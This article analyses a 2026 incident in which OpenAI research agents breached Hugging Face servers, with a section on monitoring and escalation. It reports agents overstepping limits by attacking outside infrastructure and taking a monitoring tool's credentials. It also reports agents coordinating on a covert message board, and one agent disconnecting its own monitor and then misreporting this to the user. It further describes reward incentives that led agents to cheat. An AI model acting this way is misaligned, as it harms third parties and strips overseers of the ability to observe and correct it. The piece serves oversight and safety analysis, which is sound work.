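OpenAI could also redact the independent report. Wijk and colleagues note where OpenAI removed details and say that no important omission went unmarked. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. The team acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The report's figures were still the standard ones in November, when Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da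 IA* (2026) repeated them with the main caveats.

### Whether the new monitoring would have been in time

Before July, OpenAI monitored its agents' chains of thought mainly when staff used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitor checks for behavior such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

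OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The claim would therefore hold even if the alert had come as late as 29 hours after the first message on the main board.

The agents were remarkably open in their reasoning, and one described the message board as "a covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI tested one of its safeguards, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, on records from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

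A monitor that developers tune after an incident will naturally appear to work well on that incident. OpenAI says that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it does not give a false-alarm rate. That rate is especially important in ExploitGym, because agents whose job is to break into software will write suspicious things even when they follow the rules.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not cover safeguards and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The result may not hold for later models, since GPT-6 Astra can leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

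An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs within six hours, and at that pace a day's warning would have been ample. But they had two weeks' warning on 27 June and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI's most useful change may therefore be that teams receiving a page are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every run of a given test at once, and that stop a test if nobody answers the page.

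Its changes also include a list of events that staff must escalate, and unauthorised coordination between agents will be on it. Under such a rule, the discovery of the message board in June would have been a reason to act even if the board had done no visible damage.

The monitoring also has to withstand interference from the agents being monitored. During the activity of 19 July, agents obtained credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two further cases from October. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had disconnected a program from its monitor while moving the program, then told the user that it had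 not.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. An agent that can edit the code around a monitor can disable the monitor even if it has no plan to escape oversight. The monitor should therefore run where the agents have no access, and a missing signal from it should raise an alarm.

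### Isolation, escalation or topology

*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The company's report traces part of this to training. Agents that exploited their environment to get around a broken or missing tool sometimes received a reward, and such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level in that run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not allowed to, rose sharply.

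Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the scoring of the July test was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour. He and two co-authors examined how the test graded its agents. An agent that admitted failure got the same grade as one caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article of 16 October.

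The incentive is easy to write down. Let a pass be worth 1 and an honest failure 0, let $p$ be the chance that cheating succeeds, and let $c$ be the penalty for being caught. For an agent that cannot solve its task, cheating pays whenever

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0$$

With no penalty, cheating is worth trying if it has any chance of success. If it works one time in ten, a penalty of just over 0.11 would be enough to make it not worth trying. But a penalty could also teach agents to hide their cheating better, and it does nothing about cheating that the scorer never detects.

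These explanations concern why the agents misbehaved. Isolation and escalation explain why nobody stopped them better than topology does. OpenAI had planned no links between the agents, but a shared server with a shared password connected them. An orchestrator would not have closed that route, since its sub-agents could have used the same server to write to one another without going through it. Decentralised communication did not make the agents hard to observe either, because nearly all their messages were in one place on a server that OpenAI ran. Staff had seen an earlier board in May and again in June, but had no rule requiring them to stop.

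The topology that emerged increased the harm the agents could do. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. When one agent found working credentials, all the others could use them. After one agent developed a technique on the morning of 11 July, hundreds were using it within hours. If the agents had remained isolated, an agent with the same intentions would have had to make each of these discoveries itself.

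The case is therefore a good reason for overseers to check that isolated agents really are isolated, but it is weak evidence on whether a planned decentralised workflow is riskier than a centralised one. There was no comparison group working under an orchestrator, and OpenAI had switched off several safeguards that it uses in its products. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents tried to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100 times less often when they had the instructions and scaffolding of its commercial products.

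Outside authorities may not hear of the next such case unless the developer chooses to tell them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only for models they have placed on the market. The research model that drove the attack was never placed on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it is unclear whether its small part in the attack would require a report.
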